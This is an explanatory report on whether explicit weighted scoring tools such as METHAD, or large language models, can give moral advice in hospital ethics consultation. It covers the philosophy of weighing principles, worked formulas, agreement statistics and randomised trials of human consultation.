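# Explicit Weighted Tools and Language Models as Sources of Moral Advice in Hospitals

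## Who gives moral advice in hospitals, and what software now offers it

Ethics consultation is a hospital service in which one person, a small team or a committee advises on moral questions in a patient's care. People use it when they are unsure or cannot agree about what should happen to a patient, such as whether to stop a treatment or who may decide for someone unconscious. Over the past two decades, researchers have proposed software that would help with this work or take it over. Some of that software, which this report calls "explicit tools", applies rules or numerical weights that anyone can read and change. The rest consists of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text, answer in prose and contain no written list of moral weights.

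One case shows how differently the three kinds of adviser work. A 45-year-old woman is bleeding from a stomach ulcer, and a transfusion would very probably save her life. She is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses it, knowing that she may die. She has decisional capacity, meaning she can understand the relevant information, reason about the choices and state a choice. Her physician asks for advice.

A human consultant would start by talking to people. One example comes from the university hospital in Turin, where the consultants were specialists in legal medicine, not ethicists. *A medico-legal approach to developing a structured decision-making process* (Tattoli and Santovito, 2025) reviews 16 consultations there about adults who refused blood outside emergencies. The specialist spoke first with the referring physicians, then met the wider team and read the records, and then met the team and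 the patient together. The written report covered the diagnosis, the risks of refusing and the alternatives, and all parties signed the patient's decision. Thirteen of the patients had their procedures under blood-sparing protocols and left hospital without a transfusion. Two moved to other facilities, and in one case the team withheld the procedure because they judged it too risky without blood.

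The woman with the ulcer has less time, but the outcome would probably be similar. After discussion with her and her doctors, the recommendation would be to respect her refusal, try every treatment except donor blood and record what she said. Most ethicists would support this. According to Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, the majority view in the field is that autonomy prevails in such cases, even if the patient is certain to die.

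Explicit tools give their advice as a number. METHAD, a prototype built by the same group, asks the user for up to twenty values about the patient and the proposed treatment, then returns a number between 0 (strongly against treating) and 1 (strongly in favour), with 0.5 as the dividing line. In their worked example of a competent patient refusing treatment, the running value rose sharply as the tool counted the medical benefit, fell once it also counted the patient's capacity, and ended on the side of not intervening.

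Whether a language model gives a clinician an essay or a verdict depends a good deal on how she phrases the question. In 2023 Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT a related case, in which a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section. According to *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026), the chatbot wrote one paragraph for each of four moral principles and gave no verdict. Models will give verdicts if told to. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) instructed five models to answer yes or no to 60 short cases, three times each, and got a usable answer 897 times out of 900. In the other three instances, one model refused the same case on every run.

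### What an ethics consultation is

The fullest count of ethics consultation services comes from the United States. For *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a national sample of general hospitals in 2017 and 2018. They estimated that 86% had a service and that these services handled about 68,000 cases a year. The cases were very unevenly spread, with a median of three per service per year. In about two thirds of hospitals with an active service, a small team usually does the consultations. Just under half of the people who give the advice are physicians or nurses, and about another 30% are social workers, chaplains or administrators. Only 8% had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. Services can be much scarcer elsewhere. *The VALUE Study*, from a hospital in Rome, describes them as limited to a few hospitals in Italy.

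In every US hospital with an active service, anyone involved in a case may ask for a consultation. In practice, doctors make most of the requests. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) reports 243 consultations over eleven years at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Doctors requested 81% of them, relatives 9.5% and nurses 5%, and a patient requested one.

A competent patient who refuses treatment is not the typical subject of a consultation either. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* covers 24 consultations at another German hospital, 20 of them about patients who lacked decisional capacity. The usual reason for requesting a consultation was uncertainty about whether a treatment's benefits outweighed its harms. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* reports that staff at a US academic hospital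 sought help with conflicts, with working out who the right surrogate was, and with patients who had neither capacity nor anyone to speak for them. The transfusion case is more clear-cut than most of these, but it is useful because the standard answer is fairly settled, which makes an adviser's mistake easy to spot.

Consultations often end without a single recommended course of action. On average, the services that Fox and colleagues surveyed recommended one best course in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 50%, and made no recommendation in 4%. The Aachen service starts with a facilitated meeting, in which one or two committee members help the parties reach their own solution. It normally makes a recommendation only if that fails or if someone wants advice. It made one in 131 of the 236 consultations with a recorded outcome, each time at the request of the people who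 had consulted it.

If software outputs a number between 0 and 1, that number can serve as a recommendation about one proposed treatment. It is a poor substitute for a list of acceptable options, although a value near 0.5 is perhaps the closest equivalent, and it does not get a family and a surgical team to talk to each other.

### The four principles

Consultants and software builders draw on the same four moral principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Beneficence requires staff to promote the patient's welfare, and non-maleficence requires them not to harm the patient. Respect for autonomy requires them to honour the patient's informed decisions about her own body. Justice requires a fair distribution of healthcare resources among patients.

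The list does not rank the principles. Each is "prima facie", meaning that it binds unless another principle outweighs it in the case at hand. For the woman with the ulcer, beneficence favours transfusing and autonomy forbids it. *Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, found that all the papers it covered on Jehovah's Witnesses and blood described the problem as a conflict between those two principles. American patients have a legal right to refuse blood, but the surgeon may still have to judge how clearly the patient expressed her wishes.

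Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) observe in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that autonomy often takes priority in practice. This priority is a habit of the field and is not part of Beauchamp and Childress's list of principles. Whoever applies the principles has to judge how much each one counts. An explicit tool has to express that judgement as a moral weight, a number for how much one consideration counts against the others.

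### How each kind of software reaches an answer

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic of an explicit tool. Suppose it takes three inputs between 0 and 1: the expected benefit of the treatment, its risk, and whether a patient with capacity refuses it. For the bleeding woman these stand at 0.9, 0.1 and 1. Let the weights be 3, −2 and −5. The tool multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

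3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 − 5 × 1 = −2.5

An S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives about 0.08, which is strong advice against transfusing. If the weight on refusal is changed from −5 to −2 and the facts of the case stay the same, the total becomes 0.5, the output becomes 0.62, and the tool recommends transfusing the woman against her will. The whole moral disagreement is about that one weight, which anyone who opens the file can find.

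METHAD does a larger version of the same sum, using a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a small network of named concepts joined by weighted links. Facts about the case feed into concepts such as "autonomy", which feed into the recommendation, and the program repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. People can set the weights by hand, or a program can search for weights that reproduce human ethicists' decisions on past cases.

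A language model takes the clinician's written description of the case, calculates how probable each possible next word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers set during training, first on a vast body of writing and then, usually, in further rounds in which the developer rewards the kinds of answer it wants. Developers also set limits on what a model should say, and Meier cites these limits as a reason chatbots often avoid giving a definite moral answer.

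Some companies let anyone download the numbers that make up their models, but this does not make the models explicit tools, because none of those numbers is labeled "autonomy" or "risk". A model can write a paragraph about autonomy that a reader may find persuasive, but the paragraph may not describe what produced the advice. In Meier's view, the answers may come to match majority opinion without being based on moral reasons at all.

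### Four points of comparison

Auditability is how well an outsider can find out what produced a piece of advice and check it. Human services set a lower standard here than one might expect. In the US survey, they recorded consultations in some form in the patient's medical record 81% of the time, but included a detailed description or analysis only 52% of the time.

Trust is clinicians' readiness to act on the advice. Trust can be misplaced, so a finding that doctors trust a tool is not evidence that they should. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain the advice and bear the consequences if it is wrong. In Turin, a signed document shows who is accountable.

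Writers use "consistency" for three different things. Repeat consistency is giving the same answer when the same case comes up again. Like-case consistency is giving the same answer to cases that differ only in morally irrelevant ways, such as whether the patient with the ulcer is a woman or a man. Agreement between advisers is how often different people or models give the same answer to the same case.

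An adviser can give repeatable answers that differ from those of other advisers. In the test by Mitsuyama and colleagues, the small model Llama-3-8B gave the same answer on all three runs in every one of the 60 cases. But it approved the proposed action only 17% of the time, while the other four models approved it between 39% and 44% of the time.

An explicit tool with fixed weights always gives the same number for the same inputs, and it cannot respond to a patient's sex if sex is not an input. Its weak point is that the inputs depend on the judgment of the person filling in the form. METHAD's inputs include the patient's perceived quality of life, and two clinicians might well enter different figures for the same patient.

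Agreement between advisers has a statistical catch. Two advisers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an ethicist and a chatbot each judge 100 proposed treatments, and each approves 80. They both approve 72, both reject 12 and disagree on the other 16, so they agree on 84%. Two advisers who each approved 80% of treatments at random would agree, on average, on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which means their agreement rate is halfway between the rate expected by chance and 100%.

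A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Mugu and colleagues follow the convention that values from 0.41 to 0.6 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.8 are substantial. In their study, Google's Gemini 1.5 matched the majority view of five physicians on 22 of 44 yes-or-no cases, and its kappa was 0.

Kappa can also be calculated for more than two advisers. The five models that Mitsuyama and colleagues tested agreed in 79% of pairwise comparisons, for a kappa of 0.55. The models answered "no" more often than "yes", so they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. None of these figures measures whether the advice was right, since two advisers who make exactly the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

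### What hospitals actually use

Very little of this software routinely gives moral advice in hospitals. The best recent survey is *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026), an editorial in the August issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Stroud and Sharp define an "AI agent" as a generative system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, with limited human oversight. Hospitals already use such agents for scheduling, triage, clinical notes and diagnostic support.

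The editorial mainly describes opportunities for ethics consultation. An agent might summarise a patient's record, look up the relevant laws and hospital policies, draft the note after a family meeting, or gather the views of the people involved. Most of these tasks are clerical. The Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory, a framework from Dutta Roy that applies several ethical theories to one case, comes closer to giving advice. In the future, according to Stroud and Sharp, it could offer ethicists a second opinion and help clinicians at hospitals that have no ethics service. They also have the impression that bioethicists are somewhat more sceptical of these tools than other health professionals are.

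Explicit tools for consultation are no further along. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, classifies METHAD as implemented rather than conjectured, but adds "proof of concept" in brackets. "Implemented" here means that the program had been written. METHAD's developers trained it on 69 cases. One of them, Meier, would leave real decisions to humans for now and use both kinds of software for teaching. Outside consultation, explicit moral weights are used routinely in the score that ranks American patients waiting for donor lungs.

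Unlike METHAD, language models don't require anyone to install anything, so a doctor with a phone can describe a case to a chatbot even if the ethics committee disapproves. The trade article *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* reports on this informal use. In it, the bioethicist Craig Klugman tells clinicians to consult such a tool only where hospital policy allows it, to ask for a policy if there is none, and to check with a human ethicist in any case.

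## Philosophical arguments about putting numbers on moral principles

An explicit tool needs a number for every moral consideration it counts. Philosophers disagree about whether any such numbers could be right, and most of their arguments are older than the software. They dispute whether, when two moral principles conflict, people should use their judgement, follow a more detailed rule, rank the principles or weigh them.

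### Judgement and the demand for reasons

The idea of a prima facie duty comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross listed several, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. He thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to help them, but he did not say by how much. When duties conflict, a person has to study the situation until she forms an opinion about which duty matters more there. Ross wrote that "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down" for comparing the strength of duties. He compared this opinion to an opinion about a poem, which nobody reaches by logical steps from the poem's beauties and defects.

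Ross nevertheless used numbers to make a point about promises. Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought it would be wrong to break the promise, and that only a much bigger difference could justify it. In a footnote he added that good comes in definite amounts, although we cannot measure them accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry also finds a quantitative strand in his theory, because in the same paragraph where he rules out general rules, Ross describes the right act as the one with the "greatest balance" of prima facie rightness over wrongness.

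Beauchamp and Childress adopted Ross's account and tried to make the judgement it relies on more disciplined. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient turns out to need her. She considers how urgent the library trip is, whether it could wait, and whether a colleague could handle the emergency. If the patient would probably die without her, the patient's life outweighs the promise.

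They also set six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. *Challenging Operations*, a paper on ethics for humanitarian aid workers, lists these from their 2009 edition. There must be good reasons to act on the overriding principle, the aim must be achievable, and there must be no morally better alternative. The infringement must be the smallest that will achieve the aim. Staff must also minimise any bad effects and treat everyone affected impartially.

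Tomlinson argues in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress* that an earlier version of this list fails at its purpose. The conditions only help people find the option that infringes their principles least, except for the demand for good reasons, which assumes that someone already has them. For example, the doctors of the woman with the bleeding ulcer could try every blood-sparing technique, conclude that only a transfusion will save her, and plan to give as little blood as possible. They would then have met the conditions about alternatives and minimal infringement without having any reason to rank her life above her refusal or below it.

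Tomlinson also examines Beauchamp and Childress's own verdicts, including one on Larry McAfee, a quadriplegic man who wanted to disconnect his ventilator and die. They endorsed a court's finding that his right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving life. (McAfee later withdrew his demand, after disability groups offered him alternatives to the institutions where he had been living.) Elsewhere, Beauchamp and Childress say that overriding a patient's choice for his own good becomes easier to justify as the risk of irreversible harm rises. Tomlinson says they never explain why that principle did not apply to McAfee, whose life was at stake, and he concludes that balancing, as they practise it, is intuition.

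This criticism matters for software because a moral weight only partly fills the gap that Tomlinson found. A file with −5 next to "refusal" shows how much a refusal counts but includes no argument for choosing −5 over −2.

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected, more fundamentally, that the four principles were a list of topics worth thinking about, with no theory connecting them, and so gave nobody a method for reaching a decision. Gert instead proposed a set of moral rules and a list of features that bear on whether people should generally be allowed to break a rule, such as whether they break it intentionally or only knowingly. He and his colleagues defended this approach against a rival method in *Common morality versus specified principlism* (Gert et al., 2000).

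### More detailed rules and ranked lists

In 1990, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification as a rival to weighing principles against each other. People using this method rewrite one of two conflicting principles in more detail until the conflict goes away. Richardson's main example is a severely malformed newborn whose parents want doctors to withhold food and water. Three norms seem to apply: not killing innocent people, respecting parents' reasonable choices, and acting in the interests of people in one's care. Richardson narrows the norm about parents' choices so that it covers only choices that respect the child's rights.

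A specified norm looks like an if-then rule, which ought to appeal to programmers, but someone still has to decide whether the "if" condition is met. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (DeMarco and Ford, 2006) discusses Beauchamp's rule for Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood for their child, which is to respect the parents' refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. DeMarco and Ford think that deciding whether a particular refusal is neglect requires weighing the harm to the child against the parents' authority, and that the rule then hides this weighing.

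They make a similar point about a harder case. An infant with trisomy 18, a severe chromosomal disorder, has a serious heart defect, an oesophagus that does not reach the stomach and a 10% chance of surviving the first year. The parents do not want surgery. Richardson's rule tells doctors to respect the parents' choice if it respects the child's rights, but the question the doctors need to answer is whether this child has a right to surgery.

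DeMarco and Ford defend balancing, but they distinguish intuitive balancing, in which someone asserts that one value matters more than another without giving reasons, from deliberative balancing, in which they give reasons. For example, if a child will certainly die without a treatment that carries little risk or burden, those facts are the reasons for overriding the parents' refusal, and the answer might change if the treatment were riskier or the benefit smaller. People who disagree with the decision can then see the reasons for it and how close it was. By this standard, a list of weights is intuitive balancing unless whoever sets the weights publishes their reasons.

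The two methods are probably closer than this dispute suggests. *On value compatibility* calls the sharp division between them misleading, because specifying norms carefully can leave fewer conflicts to balance. Both methods also need some account of what is good for a person, as *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues, and so does any tool with an input for "benefit". Scoring the transfusion at 0.9 assumes that survival is what counts, and a patient who believes that the blood would deprive her of eternal life would not accept that score.

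Another option is to rank the principles. In *Resolving Conflicts Among Principles*, Veatch (1995) proposed combining ranking with balancing. He would balance the principles that concern consequences, such as beneficence and non-maleficence, against each other, and separately balance the other principles, such as respect for autonomy. The result from the second group would then take absolute priority. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Under such a ranking, no amount of medical benefit could outweigh the woman's refusal.

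Raanan Gillon, who did much to popularise the four principles in Britain, argued in the title of a 2003 article that respect for autonomy "should be first among equals". The phrase is vaguer than Veatch's proposal. In an explicit tool, it could mean a large weight on autonomy, which enough benefit could still outweigh, or a strict ranking that puts autonomy first. One advantage of writing a program is that the programmer has to settle which meaning is intended.

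### Why a fixed weight might be wrong

Giving a consideration a fixed weight means assuming that it counts the same amount wherever it appears. Philosophers call this assumption atomism and its denial holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* entry, most ethical theorists took atomism for granted until the end of the twentieth century, but holism may now be the more common view. This is largely due to Jonathan Dancy, who collected examples of reasons whose force changes with the context. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone extracted it by force. The fact that a person would enjoy something is normally a reason to help him do it, but it is a reason not to help if he enjoys humiliating people. A person's need for help is a stronger reason to help when nobody else is around.

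In hospital cases, too, the weight of a consideration depends on the circumstances. A patient's refusal counts for a great deal if she understands it, much less if she is delirious, and perhaps nothing if her brother is threatening her.

Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that reasons depend on context in so many ways that no finite set of principles could describe how. Holism alone would rule out software with fixed weights but leave open that a more complicated formula might be right, whereas particularism would rule out any formula that anyone could write down. A language model would not obviously do better, since its billions of numbers, though nobody can read them, are also a finite specification.

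Several philosophers doubt that holism leads to particularism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* entry sets out a well-known argument against particularism, the stronger of the two views. According to the argument, good moral judges can reach a verdict from the ordinary facts of a case. Unless this ability is inexplicable, they must have at least an implicit grasp of regularities that connect the facts to the verdict, and moral principles state those regularities. The argument does not show that the regularities are simple, or that anyone has found them.

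Shelly Kagan's 1988 objection concerns how people work out how much a consideration weighs. They usually compare two cases that differ in one respect. James Rachels, for example, imagined a man who will inherit a house if his young cousin dies. In one version, the man finds the boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other, the water is already running, and the man lets the boy drown. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

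Kagan used the term "additive fallacy" for the inference that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other. The inference assumes that each factor adds its own separate amount to a total. The distinction between killing and letting die might matter a great deal when a doctor switches off a ventilator, even if it doesn't matter in Rachels's example of a child who is drowned, or left to drown, in a bath. A weighted sum makes the same assumption, because the effect of changing one input never depends on the others.

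Incommensurability is a different problem. For decision-making, two values are incommensurable if no single scale can adequately represent how strongly each one counts before the person chooses between them. Staying alive and keeping faith with one's religion may be incommensurable in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning adds that saying "this duty is stronger" may only restate the conclusion that this is the duty to act on.

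Yet people compare such things all the time. DeMarco and Ford point out that a surgeon who applies only non-maleficence still has to balance the possible harms of surgery, including death, lost function, changed behaviour and cost, which share no scale. The encyclopedia entry also replies that even if values have no common measure, it may be useful to reason as though they did, just as physicists use gas laws that hold exactly only for idealised gases. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the cases.

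### A refusal and a request

A very small tool shows where the approximation breaks down. It has two inputs. The patient's wish is +1 if she wants the treatment and −1 if she refuses it, and medical benefit runs from +1 (very beneficial) to −1 (very harmful). The weights a and b are positive:

Score = a × wish + b × benefit

The tool recommends treatment if the score is positive. A patient with decisional capacity who refuses a highly beneficial treatment has a score of −a + b, so the tool honours her refusal only if a is at least as large as b. Another patient with capacity who requests a clearly harmful treatment has a score of a − b, so the tool declines his request only if b is at least as large as a. If the weights differ at all, one of these scores is positive and the tool wrongly recommends treatment for that patient.

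Equal weights give both patients a score of exactly zero, which the tool treats as a "no", so both get the standard answer. This works only because the benefit and harm happen to cancel exactly. If the harm is −0.8 instead of −1 and both weights are 1, the second patient's score is 0.2 and he gets his harmful treatment. No other pair of weights would turn down both patients in that case either. The problem also arises outside toy examples, since METHAD had trouble with refusals too.

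An override rule repairs the tool by checking, before any calculation, whether a patient with capacity has refused treatment. If so, the tool recommends against it. A second rule blocks any treatment with a benefit below, say, −0.5. The first rule works like what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons and prevails over them however strong they are. In his example, Ann is too tired to trust her own assessment of an investment, so she has a reason not to act on it. On this model, a competent refusal gives the doctor a reason not to act on the treatment's medical benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons reports that Raz's critics dislike the implication that people should sometimes act against the balance of reasons.

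The rules are easy to read, but they impose sharp cutoffs on matters of degree, so a patient just above the threshold for capacity has an absolute veto and one just below it has none. They also make the weights mostly irrelevant for competent patients. Once the tool has removed competent refusals and clearly harmful treatments, the only treatments left for these patients are ones they want and that will not do them much harm, and almost any pair of weights would approve those. The weights matter mainly for patients without capacity, although consultations are often about these patients.

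The other repair is an interaction term, which lets the weight of one consideration depend on another:

Score = a × wish + b × benefit + c × wish × benefit

With all three weights set to 1, any refusal scores −1, because the two terms that contain the benefit cancel out. A request scores 1 + 2 × benefit, which is −1 for the most harmful treatment and positive once the benefit rises above −0.5. Both patients now get the standard answer. In Dancy's terms, the refusal switches off the benefit as a reason for treating. The drawback is that benefit no longer has a single weight. Its weight is 0 when the patient refuses and 2 when she asks, and a reader has to work that out from the formula.

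A simpler repair is to keep the original sum and raise the cutoff, but the higher cutoff applies to everyone. If both weights are 1 and the tool recommends treatment only when the sum is above 0.5, it recommends treatment for neither of the two patients, without any rule or interaction. It would also not recommend a treatment with a benefit of 0.4 for an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows, because her wish counts as 0.

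Decisional capacity is harder to handle by addition. Capacity should make a refusal count more strongly against treatment and a request count more strongly in favour. If capacity adds or subtracts a fixed amount, it moves the score for treatment in the same direction whether the patient refuses or requests it, so the tool has to multiply the wish by the capacity. The formula for the bleeding woman avoided this problem only because its third input, refusal by a patient with capacity, already combined the two facts.

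Adding one multiplication keeps a formula fairly simple, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs. METHAD takes up to 20 inputs, which would need 20 weights in a plain sum but form 190 pairs that could interact. Nobody would include every interaction, so someone has to decide which ones matter, and Kagan argues that this takes a moral theory.

Defenders of explicit weights can also give up the claim that the numbers measure anything. A hospital might adopt weights as a public commitment about how it will decide, give its reasons, and revise the weights when they produce a verdict it cannot accept. The score that ranks American patients for donor lungs can be understood this way. This answers much of the worry about incommensurability, since a committee can commit itself to a trade-off without believing it has discovered one. It does not answer Dancy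 or Kagan, because a commitment to a formula that ignores context will still go wrong where context matters, and patients will be harmed until someone revises it.

### Whether people's stated weights predict their judgements

If people had stable moral weights, a tool builder could simply ask for them. Page (2012) tested this in *The four principles* with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland. She separated confidentiality and truth-telling from autonomy, which gave her six principles and 15 pairs. For each pair, the students chose between two general statements and rated how strongly they preferred their choice, from 1 to 9. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a standard technique, then turned each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1.

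Before doing this, the students had read four medical scenarios about IVF, a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses, a doctor's right to confidentiality when his patients might be at risk, and a patient's right to end his or her life. For each scenario, they rated on seven-point scales how ethical the action was and whether they would do the same. The table gives the average weights and their correlations with the ratings of how ethical the action was.

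| Principle | Average weight | IVF | Blood | Confidentiality | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Justice | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Autonomy | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

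The students gave non-maleficence the most weight, about one and a half times as much as the next principles. Individuals varied a lot. One student gave it 0.48, and another gave it 0.07 and put 0.47 on confidentiality. But none of the 24 correlations between the students' weights and their ratings was statistically significant, and the largest, −0.17, would explain about 3% of the variation in the ratings. For example, how much a student valued autonomy in general did not help predict what that student thought about a patient's right to die. Page found the same for what the students said they would do.

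The study is weaker evidence against weights than it may seem. With 94 people, it would probably have detected a correlation of 0.3, but it had only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.2. The weights were also noisy. The students averaged 0.32 on a measure of inconsistency where 0 is perfectly consistent and 1 is random, and the technique's inventor recommends a maximum of 0.10. The same principle can also support either choice. In the blood case, a student who cares about autonomy might side with the parents, or might think that autonomy belongs to the child. The participants were also psychology students, most of them young, with no patients to look after.

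Page suggests that the details of a situation may "re-weight" the principles, roughly as a holist would expect. She cites an earlier study of Israeli social workers, who also weighted principles differently from case to case. Neither result shows that people ought to decide this way. A student who ranks non-maleficence first and then ignores it may be responding sensibly to the details, or may just be inconsistent.

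Anyone building an explicit tool would do better to start from decisions about particular cases and look for weights that reproduce them. Researchers have estimated the implied weights of language models in the same way. An ethics committee that instead votes on the importance of autonomy in the abstract may choose weights that its own members would reject once they applied them to a real case.

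## Trials and reviews of human ethics consultation

Human consultation is the obvious standard for judging either kind of software, but there is little good evidence about what it achieves. A 2019 Cochrane review, *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, searched for controlled studies published up to September 2018 and found four randomised trials, with 1,165 patients in total. All four took place in intensive care units, three in the United States and one in Taiwan, so they are weak evidence about consultations outside intensive care.

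### The largest trial

In 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a trial with 551 adult patients in seven US hospitals. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had led to a conflict about values, or seemed likely to. Sometimes the staff and the family disagreed about whether to continue aggressive treatment. Sometimes relatives disagreed about which of them should decide, or a team member thought further treatment was futile. A computer randomly assigned 278 patients to an offer of ethics consultation and 273 to usual care.

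According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the US government body that funded the trial, the consultants explained the ethical issues in plain terms, drawing on hospital policy, published consensus statements and the law. They went through the medical facts and the patient's known or probable wishes and quality of life. If people agreed, the consultants helped them carry out the decision. Otherwise, they looked for ways to resolve the dispute.

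Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent an average of 2.95 fewer days there (about 8.7 versus 11.6), 1.44 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. They also received about one day less of artificial feeding and hydration, but this difference was not statistically significant. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that consultation made no difference to the outcomes for patients who survived. The death rate was 63% in the consultation group and 58% in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

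Many patients did not get what the computer had assigned them. In the consultation group, 67 never had a consultation, and in the usual-care group 77 had one because staff could still ask for it. In a commentary for Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, the intensive care physician Uday Nanavaty says this makes it hard to know whether consultation caused the differences. But Schneiderman and colleagues compared the groups as assigned, and this kind of mixing usually makes two groups more alike, so it is more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one. Nanavaty's other main worry, about the deaths, is harder to dismiss.

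### Counting only the patients who died

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start of a trial, but the patients who die in one group may differ from those who die in the other, because the consultation may affect who dies. If a consultation persuaded doctors to withdraw treatment from a few patients who would otherwise have recovered, those patients would die quickly and lower the average hospital stay among patients who died, even if nobody else's care had changed.

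Schneiderman took the similar death rates as evidence that consultation was not a cover for "pulling the plug". The trial was too small to show this convincingly. Its figures are compatible with anything from about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients to about 13 more.

Extra deaths could not by themselves explain the shorter stays, though. Suppose that 58 of 100 patients die after an average of 11.6 days, and that consultation adds five more deaths, each after a single day. The average stay among the dead becomes:

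(58 × 11.6 + 5 × 1) / 63 ≈ 10.8 days

That is a drop of less than one day, whereas the trial found a drop of almost three days. A more complicated explanation is still possible, in which consultation saved some patients and led to the deaths of as many others, leaving the death rates equal.

A shorter stay is not necessarily a benefit, even if the same patients would have died either way. A patient who dies in hospital stays until she dies, so a stay three days shorter means a death three days sooner. This is a benefit if she did not want to spend those days on a ventilator, but a loss if she was waiting for her son to arrive. Nanavaty quotes a mother talking to her dying daughter's husband: "We know she is dying. What is the hurry to withdraw care?" Schneiderman and colleagues called the treatments "nonbeneficial", but they applied the label to the treatment of patients who turned out to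 die, and nobody at the bedside could have known that outcome for certain.

### Trials in Taipei and San Francisco

The Taiwanese trial avoids part of this problem because it analysed every patient, including the survivors. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, studied 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital for whom a doctor or nurse had requested a consultation. The trial randomly assigned 33 cases to an individual ethics consultant and 29 to usual care, such as family meetings and help from social workers.

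The median hospital stay was 25 days in the consultation group and 70 days in the usual-care group. Counted from the start of the conflict, the median stays were 7 and 21 days, a gap of 14 days instead of 45. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but these figures suggest that much of the gap arose before anyone asked for a consultation. The groups probably differed from the start, which can easily happen with 62 people. About three quarters of the patients died, so here too a shorter stay usually meant an earlier death.

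Chen and colleagues also counted how often people reached a consensus about the goal of care, which is closer to what consultants are trying to achieve. They recorded a consensus for 85% of the consultation group and 24% of the usual-care group, but they defined it differently for each group. In the usual-care group, the staff and the patient or family had to agree on an option. In the consultation group, someone only had to follow one of the options the consultant had suggested, and a family could do that without agreeing. The researchers asked only the staff whether there was a consensus.

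Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested whether involving an ethicist earlier would help. The trial enrolled 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days at a San Francisco hospital, whether or not there was any sign of conflict. For 174 of them, a trained bioethicist reviewed the case, looked for open or hidden conflicts and tried to address them.

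Among the 108 patients who died, those with the ethicist spent 23 days in hospital, compared with 21 for those without. Both groups spent 11 days in intensive care. Ventilator days, artificial feeding and costs were also about the same, as were patients' and professionals' views of the quality of care.

The results most likely differ because Schneiderman's nurses chose patients who had a conflict to resolve, while many of Andereck's patients may not have had one. The San Francisco trial also had few deaths to analyse, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives reason to doubt that software would help by automatically offering ethical advice about every long-stay patient, since a trained ethicist who did much the same thing had no measurable effect.

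The death rates in the three trials show a pattern that is easy to miss when reading them separately.

| Trial | Patients | Died, consultation group | Died, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman and colleagues | 551 | 63% | 58% |
| Chen and colleagues | 62 | 79% | 72% |
| Andereck and colleagues | 384 | 32% | 25% |

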